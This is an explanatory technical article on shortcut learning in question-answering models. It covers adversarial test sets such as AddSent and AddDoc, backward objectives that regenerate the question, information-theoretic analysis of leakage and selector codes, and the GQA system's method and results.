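# Training question-answering models to regenerate the question as a guard against shortcut learning

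## Shortcuts in question answering and the idea of regenerating the question

Question answering, in natural language processing, is the task of answering a question asked in ordinary language. In reading comprehension, one variant of the task, the system also receives a text that contains the answer. Developers usually train a neural network for this on many thousands of examples, and the training rewards right answers regardless of how the network reached them. A network can therefore score well by exploiting patterns that arose by accident when people collected the data. One proposed remedy requires the model to also regenerate the question from the text, the part of the text it relies on, or the answer.

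### The task and its two main datasets

In extractive question answering, the answer is a span, a continuous run of words from the passage. The best-known dataset of this kind is the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, introduced in *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), with 107,785 questions on 536 Wikipedia articles. Paid crowdworkers read a paragraph, wrote up to five questions about it and highlighted the answer to each. One paragraph contains the phrase "falls under gravity", referring to precipitation. A worker asked what causes precipitation to fall, and the correct span is the single word "gravity". To answer, a reader has to find the right phrase and understand that "under" indicates a cause, not a place. Few questions demand much more than this. Of 192 examples that Rajpurkar and colleagues labelled by hand, only 13.6% required the reader to combine several sentences.

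Researchers report two scores on such data, both from 0 to 100. Exact match is the percentage of answers identical to a reference answer, and F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words.

A multi-hop question is meant to need facts from two or more passages. To collect the 112,779 questions in *HotpotQA*, Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018) mostly showed crowdworkers the opening paragraphs of two linked Wikipedia articles and asked for questions that drew on both. *Generative Context Pair Selection for Multi-hop Question Answering* (Dua, dos Santos and colleagues, 2021) discusses an example that asks for the founding year of the university that the 2011–12 VCU Rams men's basketball team represented. The passage about the team identifies the university as Virginia Commonwealth University, and the passage about the university gives the year, 1838. This is called a bridge question because the university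 is a "bridge entity" that joins the two passages. About a fifth of the questions in HotpotQA's development set, which researchers usually use for testing, instead compare two things, such as the ages of two people.

In the most common setting, the model receives ten passages per question, in random order. Two are the supporting passages, and the other eight are distractors that resemble the evidence without supporting the right answer. Yang and colleagues retrieved the distractors from Wikipedia by their word overlap with the question.

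### Shortcuts and the artifacts behind them

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder test conditions. *A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (Ho, Meissner and colleagues, 2022) uses the word for the statistical correlations in the data that make such rules work. Here, a dataset artifact is an accidental regularity in the data, and a shortcut is a rule that exploits it to give right answers on the training distribution without the reasoning the task's designers intended. For example, *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler, 2024) reports that in one popular benchmark, the answer to most questions beginning "How many" is "2". That regularity is an artifact,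 and answering "2" to every such question is the shortcut. Researchers usually split a dataset at random into training and test portions, so the same artifact appears in both, and the shortcut also raises the test score.

The crudest shortcut in reading comprehension is to choose an answer by its type. If a question starts with "When" and the passage contains only one date, a model can return that date without using the rest of the question. *Generative Question Answering* (Lewis and Fan, 2019) gives a similar example in which the question is which Bond producer would not confirm that a film had changed to accommodate the Mexican authorities. The passage mentions only one producer, Michael G. Wilson, so a model can answer correctly while ignoring the rest of the question.

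When a passage contains several dates, a model can choose the one with the most question words around it. Weissenborn, Wiese and Seiffe (2017), in *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler*, give the example of a question about when building activity occurred on St. Kazimierz Church. The passage lists three buildings with their dates, and 1688–1692 comes directly after the name of the church. A careful reader would connect that list to an earlier sentence about building activity, but the rule works without that step. Weissenborn and colleagues designed a simple network, FastQA, around this combination of type and nearby words, and it performed competitively with much more complex systems of the time. In extreme cases, the question nearly copies one sentence of the passage. Ho and colleagues reproduce a SQuAD question about what one must find to tell a normal fault from a thrust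 fault; the passage has a sentence in nearly the same words, with "the key bed" in place of "what".

Models can often use shortcuts to answer multi-hop questions, even though these questions were meant to prevent them. In *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019) describe a HotpotQA question about the former name of the animal that a certain nature reserve protects. A reader is supposed to learn from the reserve's passage that the animal is the bonobo, but can skip this step because only one of the ten passages is about an animal, and it contains the former name, "pygmy chimpanzee". Min and colleagues built a model that reads each passage separately and cannot combine information across passages. It scored 67.08 F1, while the best systems they listed scored just under 70. It still scored 52.13 when they cut each question to five words,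 starting from the question word.

People can do the same. On 200 bridge questions, graduate students scored 87.37 F1 with all ten passages and 82.06 when Min and colleagues withheld one of the two supporting passages. Of 100 bridge questions the team sorted by hand, 27 needed more than one passage. Another 35 could be answered from one passage, but only because the distractors were weak, usually with nothing else in the context of the right type, and 26 contained more clues than needed. In *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, Chen and Durrett (2019) tested a model that scores each sentence separately. It could locate the answer for more than half of the questions in each of two datasets, HotpotQA and WikiHop. They warn that this method may overstate the model's performance on HotpotQA, where one sentence can contain several plausible answers.

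### Two test sets on which the shortcuts fail

A shortcut can exist without a given model using it. A model could reach the correct answer "1838" by using two passages or by relying on the word "founded", and the answer alone doesn't show which. To distinguish the two, researchers alter the test examples so that the shortcut leads to a wrong answer but the correct answer doesn't change.

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, did this for SQuAD by adding one sentence to the end of each passage, a sentence that almost answers the question. Their main procedure, AddSent, has four steps, which they illustrate with a question about which ABC division handles domestic television distribution:

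1. A program changes the meaning of the question. It swaps nouns and adjectives for antonyms, and names and numbers for words with similar vectors, so that "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. It looks up a fake answer of the same type as the true one, here "Central Park", in a fixed table of 26 types.
3. About fifty hand-written rules turn the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
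4. Five crowdworkers each correct the grammar, and three others discard any version that is still ungrammatical or that conflicts with the true answer.

AddSent then tries every surviving version on the model under test and keeps the one that lowers the model's score the most. A variant, AddOneSent, picks a surviving version at random, so the choice does not depend on the model. Human F1 fell from 92.6 to 79.5 on AddSent but only to 89.2 on AddOneSent. Jia and Liang attribute most of the larger drop to ordinary mistakes, which are more likely to affect the score when the worst of up to five attempts counts.

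Models did far worse than people. One question concerned the quarterback who was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. The added sentence gave a quarterback named Jeff Dean jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", and a strong model of the day changed its answer from John Elway to Jeff Dean. Across sixteen published models, the average F1 fell from 75.4 to 36.4. A model's robustness drop is its ordinary score minus its score on a test set where the shortcut fails, so the average drop here was 39 points. Better pretrained models have smaller drops, but the drops have not disappeared. In a small project, *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026) tested ELECTRA-base, a network of 110 million parameters, before any training on adversarial examples and measured 85.46 exact match on SQuAD and 68.90 on AddSent.

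In *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, Jiang and Bansal (2019) added whole passages to HotpotQA examples. They had sampled 50 bridge questions and found that in 26, a few keywords led directly to the answer without the first hop. Their procedure, AddDoc, copies the supporting passage that contains the answer and replaces the answer in the copy with something similar ("Mumbai" with "Delhi", "Goalkeeper" with "Defender"). The chain of facts from the question would still lead to this new answer and make it legitimate, so AddDoc also replaces the passage's title in the copy with a random title from the dataset. If the copy mentions the title of the other supporting passage, AddDoc replaces that title in the same way. A model could recognize the copy by a title that appeared nowhere else, so AddDoc adds another passage containing that title. Each added passage replaces one of the original distractors,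 so the total stays at ten. AddDoc doesn't change comparison questions.

In the VCU example, the copy changes the name to "Dartmouth University" and the founding date to 1938, but keeps the location in Richmond, Virginia, and the description as a former medical department of Hampden-Sydney College. A model that had answered 1838 now answered 1938. Dua and colleagues attribute the error to the component that selects passages, which they think relied on cues such as "founded" and neglected the rest of the question. Even a slightly more thorough word match would have avoided the error, because the question contains "VCU", which appears in the true passage but not in the copy.

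Jiang and Bansal's baseline fell from 42.32 to 26.67 exact match when they added four copies for each supporting passage that contained the answer. In 96.3% of the cases where it went from right to wrong, the new answer overlapped one of the added copies, which is good evidence that the copies caused the errors. But some questions in the test can be answered from one passage. For example, one asks who produced Jennifer Kent's directorial debut, and a single passage names both the debut and its producers. Bhuiya and colleagues also object that the copies share no entity with the other passages, so they don't form a believable chain. The extra passage with the matching title only partly addresses this objection, because it has no connection to the question. A high score on adversarial HotpotQA therefore rules out one kind of word matching but not subtler shortcuts.

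Large language models seem to fail in that subtler way. Bhuiya and colleagues found that they tend to ignore misleading word cues, but their F1 fell by up to a relative 45% when the context contained a complete and plausible chain to a wrong answer. Models also still use simple type matching. In *CRiT-QA*, Yun, Kwon and Kim (2026) asked a language model for the county of Mark Dismore's birthplace and supplied a passage about Greenfield, the seat of Hancock County, Indiana. It correctly answered "Hancock County", but when asked where Dismore was born, it replied that the question was unanswerable. On their test set, which combines invented facts with false chains, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 44.27 exact match, against 66.28 on HotpotQA. Yun and colleagues caution against a strict comparison because the datasets differ in structure, and false chains account for only part of the difficulty.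 For the smaller Qwen2.5-7B, replacing real facts with invented ones lowered the score by 10.19 points, and the false chains lowered it by a further 5.47.

### The proposal and its three forms

The usual training loss, or forward objective, rewards a high probability p(*a* | *q*, *c*) for the answer *a* given the question *q* and the passages *c*. It does not require the model to use every part of the question. A backward objective rewards generating the question from the passage, the selected evidence (the passages or sentences the model selects as input to its answering component) or the answer. Lewis and Fan describe the aim as training a model to "explain the whole question, not just to answer it". In the VCU case, the hope is that the model would assign a low probability to the words "VCU Rams" given a passage about Dartmouth.

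A system that "regenerates" the question computes the question likelihood, which is the probability it assigns to the given question when conditioned on a candidate answer or piece of evidence. It multiplies the probabilities of the question's words, each conditioned on the words before it. The term "regenerating" can mislead, because the system need not write out a question when someone uses it. Two of the three forms of the proposal use generative scoring, which means choosing an answer or passage at test time by how probable it makes the question.

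| Role of question generation | Example | Kept at test time |
|---|---|---|
| Question likelihood chooses the answer | Lewis and Fan | Answer prior and question generator |
| Question likelihood chooses the evidence | Dua and colleagues | Passage-pair prior, question generator and a standard answering model |
| Question generation is only an auxiliary loss | Wang, Yuan and Trischler | Answering function only |

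Lewis and Fan's model returns the answer with the highest value of p(*q* | *a*, *c*) p(*a* | *c*). The second factor is a prior, an estimate of how likely each span is to be an answer before the question is known. If all the probabilities were exact, the product would rank the candidates as p(*a* | *q*, *c*) does, by Bayes' rule. There is no separate answering model, so every answer's score depends on how probable the question is given that answer.

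Dua and colleagues apply the same scoring one step earlier. For each pair of passages, their system multiplies the probability of the question given that pair by a prior for the pair, and keeps the pair with the highest product. A conventional model then reads the question and the chosen pair and extracts the answer. Generative scoring therefore only determines which passages the answering model receives, and the model can still use a shortcut that works within the chosen pair.

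An auxiliary loss is an extra training objective whose output is not used at test time. Wang, Yuan and Trischler (2017), in *A Joint Model for Question Answering and Question Generation*, trained a single network on alternating batches, some for answering questions and some for generating a question from an answer. Both tasks used the same encoder, the part of the network that turns text into internal vectors. At test time the network answers the question without checking how probable the question was, so any benefit must come from how question generation changed the shared weights during training. Wang and colleagues were partly motivated by psychology research in which students who devised questions while reading did better on comprehension tests. Tang, Duan and colleagues (2017), in *Question Answering and Question Generation as Dual Tasks*, also trained the two tasks together, but with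 a separate model for each and a training term that exploits the probabilistic relation between them. Both groups aimed for higher accuracy on ordinary test sets, and a model can improve on those while using shortcuts as much as before, or more.

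## What regenerating the question can and cannot force

Supporters of the backward objective expect a model to keep learning from an example after a shortcut has made the answer easy, and simple arithmetic supports this expectation. It is harder to show that the model then learns to find the right evidence, because it can assign the question a high probability in several ways that have little to do with the facts behind the answer.

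### Saturation of the answer loss

The forward objective is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the right answer. Suppose a model has found a shortcut and gives the right answer a probability of 0.99. Its loss is then about 0.01. Training changes the weights in proportion to the slope of the loss, and the slope with respect to the network's score for the right answer has size 1 − *p*, which is also 0.01 here. The example therefore has almost no further effect on the model, even if the model ignored most of the question. Lewis and Fan call this saturation and hold it partly responsible for the use of artifacts.

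Suppose the same model must also generate the 12-word question, and it gives each word a probability of 0.2. The loss on the question is −12 ln 0.2, or about 19.3 nats, roughly 1,900 times the loss on the answer. The slope at each word is 0.8, so the example continues to change the weights.

The argument is strongest for datasets in which the shortcut almost never fails. If the shortcut gives the right answer a probability of only 0.6, the answer loss is still 0.51 nats, which leaves plenty of error for the forward objective to correct.

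A high loss also doesn't guarantee that a model has more to learn. A crowdworker who read the two passages about the VCU Rams and their university could have asked about the coach or the city instead of the founding year, and no model can reliably predict which. If the best possible prediction gives some word a probability of 0.2, a model that already predicts 0.2 has a loss of 1.6 nats on that word and, averaged over many examples, a gradient of zero. Saturation explains why learning continues with a backward objective, but it doesn't explain what the model learns. The model can reduce the remaining avoidable loss without using the passages, for example by learning that "in what" often precedes "year".

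### What the two losses require of the evidence

Information theory makes this more precise. Let *z* be the selected evidence, *q* the question and *a* the answer. The entropy H(*q*) is the average cost of encoding a question with the best possible predictions and no evidence, and H(*q* | *z*) is the average cost with the evidence. The difference is the mutual information between the two:

I(*q*; *z*) = H(*q*) − H(*q* | *z*)

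No generator can have an average loss below H(*q* | *z*). For any generator *p*, therefore,

I(*q*; *z*) ≥ H(*q*) − average of [−log *p*(*q* | *z*)]

H(*q*) depends only on the dataset, so reducing the question loss raises this lower bound. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives the same identity for text classifiers, with a label in place of the question.

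The bound can rise because the generator makes better use of the same evidence, or because the selector picks evidence that is more informative about the question. If the dataset supplies a fixed passage and the model selects nothing, I(*q*; *z*) is constant, and training can only bring the bound closer to it.

When a model answers, it already has the question, so the evidence must supply what the question lacks. The relevant quantity is I(*a*; *z* | *q*) = H(*a* | *q*) − H(*a* | *q*, *z*), and the forward objective raises a lower bound on it in the same way. The two quantities add up to the information that the evidence carries about the question and answer together:

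I(*q*, *a*; *z*) = H(*q*, *a*) − H(*q*, *a* | *z*)

= [H(*q*) + H(*a* | *q*)] − [H(*q* | *z*) + H(*a* | *q*, *z*)]

= [H(*q*) − H(*q* | *z*)] + [H(*a* | *q*) − H(*a* | *q*, *z*)]

= I(*q*; *z*) + I(*a*; *z* | *q*)

A large value for one term doesn't imply a large value for the other. Let *q* and *a* be the results of two independent tosses of a fair coin. If *z* is a copy of *q*, the first term is one bit and the second is zero, and if *z* is a copy of *a*, the values are reversed. Real passages come close to both cases. The passage about the VCU Rams shares many words with the question but doesn't contain the year, while the bare phrase "founded in 1838" contains the answer but gives little information about the question.

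The sum also shows where a backward objective can help. A selector that reads the VCU question could use the team's passage to identify the university, then pass on only the university's passage. The answering component would still find 1838, so the forward objective would not penalise the omission. But the question mentions a basketball team, and a generator that sees only the university's passage would assign those words a low probability. Keeping the team's passage would therefore reduce the question loss.

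*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) gives reason to think that selectors do drop such evidence. It studies systems in which a selector picks some of the inputs and a predictor uses only those. It proves that joint training with a penalty on the number of inputs selected favours leaving out any input that only determines which other inputs matter. In the paper's synthetic data, one variable decided which of two formulas produced the label. Three jointly trained methods selected that variable in only 24% to 62% of cases, although it mattered in every case. The first passage in a bridge question plays a similar role to that variable.

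Both terms describe what the evidence contains, however, and not how the answering component uses it.

### An example in bits

The numbers in this table are invented. They show how many bits it might take to encode one question, given different text.

| Text available to the generator | Cost of the question | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| None (language model alone) | 40 bits | – |
| The right passages | 22 bits | 18 bits |
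| A distractor | 25 bits | 15 bits |

*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* (Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues, 2025) uses the same subtraction, which it calls information gain, to measure how much a stored vector helps a language model reproduce a text. Here the right passages save 18 bits, but the distractor also saves 15, so only 3 bits depend on having the right passages. Most of the gain comes from words that the two texts share, such as names and topic vocabulary. A generator could therefore reduce its loss from 40 bits to about 25 by learning to reuse words from whatever text it receives.

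Those 3 bits can still be enough to choose correctly. The question is 2³ = 8 times as probable given the right passages as given the distractor, so if both were equally likely beforehand, the right passages now have a probability of about 89%. With eight such distractors, the right passages would still rank first, but their probability would fall to 50%. A single word in the question could also cancel the 3 bits, if its probability is 0.4 given the distractor but only 0.05 given the right passages, perhaps because the crowdworker used a synonym.

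Fluent generated questions and a low question loss are weak evidence that a system has found the right passages. The useful measure is the difference between the question's likelihood given the right evidence and its likelihood given a plausible alternative.

### A distractor that repeats the question's words

With some distractors, the question is as easy to regenerate from the wrong pair of passages as from the right one. The altered passage about "Dartmouth University" doesn't mention the VCU Rams, but a system that scores pairs of passages, as Dua and colleagues' does, can pair it with the passage about the team, which contains the team's name. Either university passage then supplies the words "university" and "founded".

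The question never gives the university's full name, so none of its words rules out Dartmouth. Unless the abbreviation "VCU" identifies the true passage, the generator can score the right pair higher only if it has learned that such a question makes sense when both passages mention the same university. If it has learned only which words tend to reappear in the question, it will give the two pairs nearly the same score.

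The average question loss can be low for both pairs, so it won't reveal this problem. For each question, a developer has to subtract one log-probability from the other and see which words account for the difference. In one of Lewis and Fan's examples, the added sentence is about objects falling on Mars, and the word "Earth" in the question separates the true answer from the false one. If no word separates the two answers, or the question is more likely given the false one, the question likelihood can't be used to reject the false answer.

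### Leakage through an encoder that has read the question

Many answering models read the question and the passage together, so the vector they compute for each passage word depends on both. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, point out that such a contextual vector may carry information from any other word in the input. A question generator that receives these vectors can recover the question even when the selected passage is irrelevant. This leakage makes the lower bound useless as a guide to the evidence, because the bound then applies to the mutual information between the question and the vectors, which can be as high as H(*q*) for any passage.

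The vectors have more than enough capacity to store a question. Kuratov and colleagues kept a language model fixed and optimised a single input vector until the model could reproduce a given text from it. With Llama-3.1-8B, one vector could reproduce 1,568 tokens (words or pieces of words) with at least 99% accuracy. The information gain on passages from books was about 4,870 bits, over a hundred times the number needed to encode the invented question. They optimised a separate vector for each text, so the result shows how much a vector can hold, and an ordinary encoder might store much less.

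*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) proves that different inputs to a standard decoder-only transformer, the design behind most large language models, almost surely produce different vectors at the last position, both before and after training. It also gives an algorithm that recovers the exact input from the vectors at all positions of one layer. A question generator would not necessarily learn to do the same, but the backward objective rewards it for recovering the question more accurately.

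In a decoder-only model, each vector depends only on the words up to that point, so the vectors of a passage can contain the question only if the question comes first. In encoders that read in both directions, such as BERT, putting the passage first does not prevent its vectors from containing the question.

The typical sign of leakage is an implausibly low question loss. Even the right passages don't fully determine what a crowdworker asked, so a loss close to zero bits is suspicious. To check, a developer can replace the selected passage with an unrelated one while the encoder still reads the question. If the question loss hardly changes, the generator isn't relying on the passage.

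### A generator that predicts the question from its own earlier words

A generator can fail the same test without any leakage through the encoder. In training, it usually receives the question's true earlier words along with the evidence. By the chain rule, I(*q*; *z*) is a sum over the words of the question, where each term measures the information *z* adds about a word once the earlier words are known. After "founded in what", the word "year" is nearly certain with or without a passage. A large pretrained model may also predict "Rams" after "VCU" without one. The better the generator is as a language model, the fewer words it needs the evidence to predict.

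An extreme version of this occurs in variational autoencoders, networks that compress a text into a vector and then regenerate the text from it. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) describes posterior collapse, a failure in which the generating part acts as a plain language model and produces text without using the vector. According to *Learning to Drop Out* (2022), this happens because the earlier words predict the next one so well that the vector becomes redundant. Pretraining adds to the problem. *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (2026) finds that, in models with a hidden variable meant to represent a reasoning strategy, a solution that doesn't use the variable can be optimal and lies close to the pretrained starting point.

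The comparison with question answering is imperfect. An autoencoder's training objective penalizes storing information in the vector, so the model can avoid the penalty by ignoring the vector. Reading a passage carries no such penalty, and in the invented example, using the passages saves the generator 18 bits. Total collapse therefore seems unlikely where the passages are informative. Partial collapse is more plausible, with the generator using the passages for a few rare names and relying on its knowledge of English for the rest. Lewis and Fan warn that their model can overfit as a language model of questions and ignore the answer.

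The question loss hardly changes when an unrelated passage replaces the right one, whether the generator is copying the question from the encoder's vectors (leakage) or relying on the question's earlier words. A developer can tell the two apart by removing the question from the encoder's input. The loss will rise sharply if the generator was copying, but will stay near the 40 bits of a language model alone if it was relying on the earlier words.

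One remedy is to delete some of the earlier words at random during training, so that the generator has to find the missing information elsewhere. *Effective Estimation of Deep Generative Language Models* (2019) discusses this for autoencoders. In question answering, it should make the generator use the passages more. But the generator could fill many of the gaps by copying words that the question shares with a passage, and it could copy them from a distractor just as well.

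### A selection that encodes the question

In most systems, the selector needs the question as input to pick relevant evidence. If developers train the selector jointly with the question generator, its choice of evidence can come to encode the question. The generator then learns to decode the question from that choice and relies less on the evidence's content.

This problem is well known in text classification, where the selected words are called a rationale. Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, named it degeneration and illustrated it with a two-label classifier. The selector works out the label from the full text, then passes on only the first word if the label is 0 and only the last word if the label is 1. The predictor can get every label right based on which of the two words it receives, even though that word does not explain the label.

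Yu and colleagues found signs of this in practice. They trained an existing method to judge from reviews whether a beer looked good, and it tended to select colour words such as "yellow". Most reviews of appearance begin with a colour, so its selector could use some colours to mark positive reviews and others to mark negative ones. They also tested a selector that received a predicted label as an extra input, which is the closest parallel to an evidence selector that has read the question. When it could select 10% of the words, accuracy rose from 82.05% to 87.10%, but the share of selected words that matched human annotations fell from 86.14% to 68.37%.

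Jethani and colleagues trained L2X, a published method, to recognise handwritten digits after selecting a single pixel from each image. It reached 96.0% accuracy. They then gave the same pixels to a separate predictor trained on randomly selected pixels, so that it could not have learned a code from the selector. Accuracy fell to 11.4%, about what guessing among ten digits would give. The selector had recognised the digit and encoded it in the pixel's location, and the first predictor had learned to decode it.

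Liu and colleagues suggest that a code can arise even without a cooperating selector. They trained a predictor on random snippets making up 10% of each beer review, and it reached about 95% accuracy on the training data. A predictor trained on full reviews scored only about 58% on the same snippets. They conclude that the first predictor had learned meaningless patterns, which is probably right, but the experiment is weaker evidence of signalling than the digit result. The first predictor did much worse on new reviews, so it may have memorised its training examples, and the second may have scored poorly because it had never seen such short fragments.

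Stronger encoders don't solve the problem. When Yuan and Yu (2025), in *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models*, replaced a small recurrent network with BERT in the standard method, the F1 score of the selected words against human annotations fell from 41.8 to 32.0. They attribute the drop to BERT's vectors for different words becoming too similar, which makes relevant words harder to distinguish. Selecting whole sentences doesn't solve the problem either. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) reports that degeneration still occurred in most cases and tended to involve the position of the selected sentence, especially the first.

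For question answering, the possible size of the code is easy to calculate. Let *c* be all the candidate passages and *N* the number of selections that the system allows. Then

I(*q*; *z*) ≤ I(*q*; *c*) + log₂ *N*

The last term limits what the choice can add. There are 45 ways to choose two passages from ten, which allows up to 5.5 bits. That is much less than the 40 bits in the question but more than the 3 bits that separated the right passages from the distractor. If the system may choose any four of 40 sentences, there are 91,390 possible selections and the limit rises to 16.5 bits. Some of this information is legitimate, because a selector that correctly picks the passages about VCU also reveals that the question is about VCU. Limiting the number of bits therefore can't separate legitimate selection from selection used as a code for the question.

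A better check is to score the selected evidence with a new generator that was never trained alongside the selector. If the question is much less probable under the new generator, the selector and the original generator had probably developed a code. Jethani and colleagues warn against training the new generator on the selector's choices, because it could learn the same code.

Another sign is that the unselected words still help predict the label. When the selector received a predicted label, Yu and colleagues could predict the label with 85.8% accuracy from the unselected words of reviews about appearance, compared with 87.0% from the selected words. They reduced the accuracy from unselected words to 73.6% by training a third network to predict the label from those words and training the selector to make that network fail.

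This remedy would be harder to apply to questions because distractors share so many words with the question that a third network could predict much of it from the unselected passages, even if the selection were perfect. Yu and colleagues had a similar problem when matching related questions from a technical forum. Their remedy raised the ranking score from 43.64 to 48.58, but the unselected words still gave a score of 46.13, partly because informative words were spread throughout the text.

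### Design conditions

Developers should block leakage first, because a leak makes every later measurement of the question likelihood misleading. The generator should receive the selected passages as plain text and encode them again without the question. This stops the question from leaking through the encoder, but it can still leak through the choice of passages. To prevent that, developers should train the generator on passages chosen without the selector. HotpotQA marks the supporting passages for each question, so they can use those. Where there are no such labels, they can follow Jethani and colleagues and train on random selections. In *Hide&Seek*, Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026) object that the predictor must then handle exponentially more possible selections as the number of inputs grows. That is a serious difficulty when the inputs are the pixels of an image, but ten passages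 form only 45 pairs.

Ellinson and colleagues instead train the selector and predictor together and replace unselected inputs with random values drawn from the data, so that the predictor can't easily tell which inputs are missing, as it could with a fixed blank. The equivalent for passages would be to fill the gaps with passages from other examples, though these might be easy to recognise if their topics don't match.

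The evidence also has to be limited. If a system can pass on all ten passages, the question likelihood does not reward leaving out the distractors, and a backward objective applied to the whole text does not constrain selection. But a limit also makes a code more advantageous. Jethani and colleagues proved that when the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many inputs as labels, a penalty on selection makes it optimal to encode the label with at most one input. Limiting the evidence is therefore safe only once the generator is independent of the selector.

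To learn to give the question a low probability when the passage is wrong, a generator needs training on negative passages as well as the right ones, as in Dua and colleagues' system. One way is to train it to identify the right passages by comparing the question's likelihood under each passage. Whatever a language model could predict without any passage then cancels out, leaving only the 3-bit difference in the invented example. This loss can saturate too, depending on the negatives. Against the distractor at 25 bits, it is about 0.12 nats. Against an unrelated passage at 35 bits, the odds are already 8,192 to 1 and the loss is about 0.0001 nats, far below the 0.01 nats of the easy answer. Useful negatives therefore share the question's words but differ from the right passages in the facts that connect those words.

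Finally, the system must keep the forward objective, because evidence can be informative about the question without containing the answer. The weight of each loss also matters. In another invented case, one pair of passages has an answer loss of 0.1 nats and a question loss of 17, while a second pair lacks the answer but repeats more of the question, with losses of 2.3 and 14. The unweighted totals are 17.1 and 16.3, so the system would choose the pair without the answer. If the question loss counts for half, the totals are 8.6 and 9.3, and the system would choose the pair with the answer. Giving the backward objective too much weight can thus reward the same word matching that it was meant to discourage.

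## Using question likelihood to choose the answer

GQA, the system Lewis and Fan presented at ICLR in 2019, meets two of these conditions. Its passage encoder never receives the question, so the question can't leak through it, and its training includes wrong answers as negatives. GQA generates the question from the whole passage rather than from selected evidence, and only the span marked as the answer changes between candidates.

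### An idea from communication theory

The approach goes back to Claude Shannon's 1948 theory of communication over a noisy channel. Someone who receives a garbled message can recover the original by estimating, for each possible message, how likely the sender was to send it and how likely the channel was to turn it into the text that arrived. In 1993, Brown and colleagues applied this to machine translation. To translate French into English, their method treats the French sentence as a garbled English one and looks for the English sentence that best accounts for it.

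*Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification* (2021) describes the general form of this method. A direct model computes p(*y* | *x*), the probability of the output given the input, while a channel model chooses the output with the highest p(*x* | *y*) p(*y*). In question answering, *x* is the question and *y* the answer. Lewis and Fan note that Echihabi and Marcu had already answered questions this way in 2003, but without the prior over answers, p(*y*). Generative models later became less popular for classification because it is hard to model a whole input text. Lewis and Fan chose this harder task for the extra training signal it provides.

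### How GQA learns and answers

For a question *q* with answer *a* and passage *c*, the training loss is

L = −log p(*a* | *c*) − Σₜ log p(*q*ₜ | *a*, *c*, *q*₍before *t*₎)

where *q*ₜ is the *t*-th word of the question. The total is −log p(*q*, *a* | *c*), the cost of the question and answer together.

The first term trains the answer prior. The prior gives every span in the passage one score based on the vectors at the span's two ends and another based on its length, then adds the two scores and converts the sums into probabilities. It doesn't take the question as input, so it can learn only what answers tend to look like, for instance that names and dates are better candidates than verbs.

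The second term trains the question decoder. GQA gives each passage word extra inputs that indicate whether it belongs to the answer and how far it is from the answer's start and end. Three more recurrent layers then encode the passage again with this information. The decoder generates the question from this new encoding one word at a time, either choosing the word from a vocabulary or copying it from the passage.

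By the chain rule, the loss also equals −log p(*q* | *c*) − log p(*a* | *q*, *c*), and the second term is the forward objective. But the first term, for the question, is usually much larger, and at this stage the decoder has trained only on correct answers, so it can still rank answers badly.

Lewis and Fan correct this in a second stage, fine-tuning. For each training question they take the set *A* of the 100 answers with the highest prior and minimise

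−log [ p(*q* | *a*, *c*) p(*a* | *c*) / Σ p(*q* | *a*′, *c*) p(*a*′ | *c*) ]

where the sum runs over every *a*′ in *A*. This is the forward objective, computed by Bayes' rule over 100 candidates. The prior stays fixed during this stage, so training can lower the loss only by changing how probable the question is under each answer. If the right answer isn't among the 100, they skip the question.

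At test time, GQA computes the prior for every span of up to 30 words and keeps the 250 with the highest priors. It runs the decoder only on these and returns the span with the highest product of question likelihood and prior.

### A worked example

In Lewis and Fan's Mars example, the passage gives the acceleration of falling objects near the Earth's surface as about 9.81 metres per second squared. According to a sentence added to the passage, an object falls about 5 times faster on Mars. The figures below are invented.

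| Candidate answer | Prior | Question likelihood | Product | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "5 times" | 0.7 | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.19 |
| "9.81 meters per second squared" | 0.3 | 10 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.81 |

The prior favours the false answer by 7 to 3, so the question has to be more than 7/3, or about 2.3, times as likely under the true answer for that answer to become the more probable one. The word "Earth" makes the question ten times as likely under the true answer, which raises that answer's probability to about 0.81. Other words can lower this ratio. If "object" and "falls" together are five times as likely under the false answer, the ratio drops from ten to two, and the false answer is more probable, at 0.54.

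The factor of ten isn't guaranteed either. The decoder can attend to the whole passage for either candidate, so it can copy "Earth" from the passage even when GQA has marked the answer about Mars. The word distinguishes the two candidates only if the decoder has learned to give it a lower probability when the marked answer is in a different sentence.

### Ordinary accuracy, ablations and cost

GQA scored 83.9 F1 on the SQuAD test set, against 86.6 for the best single model in Lewis and Fan's comparison. On CLEVR, whose questions about computer-generated images often need several steps of reasoning, GQA answered 97.7% correctly and a specialised network answered 98.9%. Generating the question is therefore a workable way to answer it, though slightly less accurate than these other models. Lewis and Fan also removed parts of GQA one at a time and measured F1 on SQuAD's development set.

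| Version of GQA | F1 |
|---|---|
| Full model | 83.7 |
| No character-based scoring of output words | 81.4 |
| No fine-tuning against wrong answers | 80.1 |
| No copying from the passage | 79.7 |
| No answer-specific encoding of the passage | 79.7 |
| No generative training (fine-tuning loss only) | 72.2 |
| Answer prior only | 16.1 |

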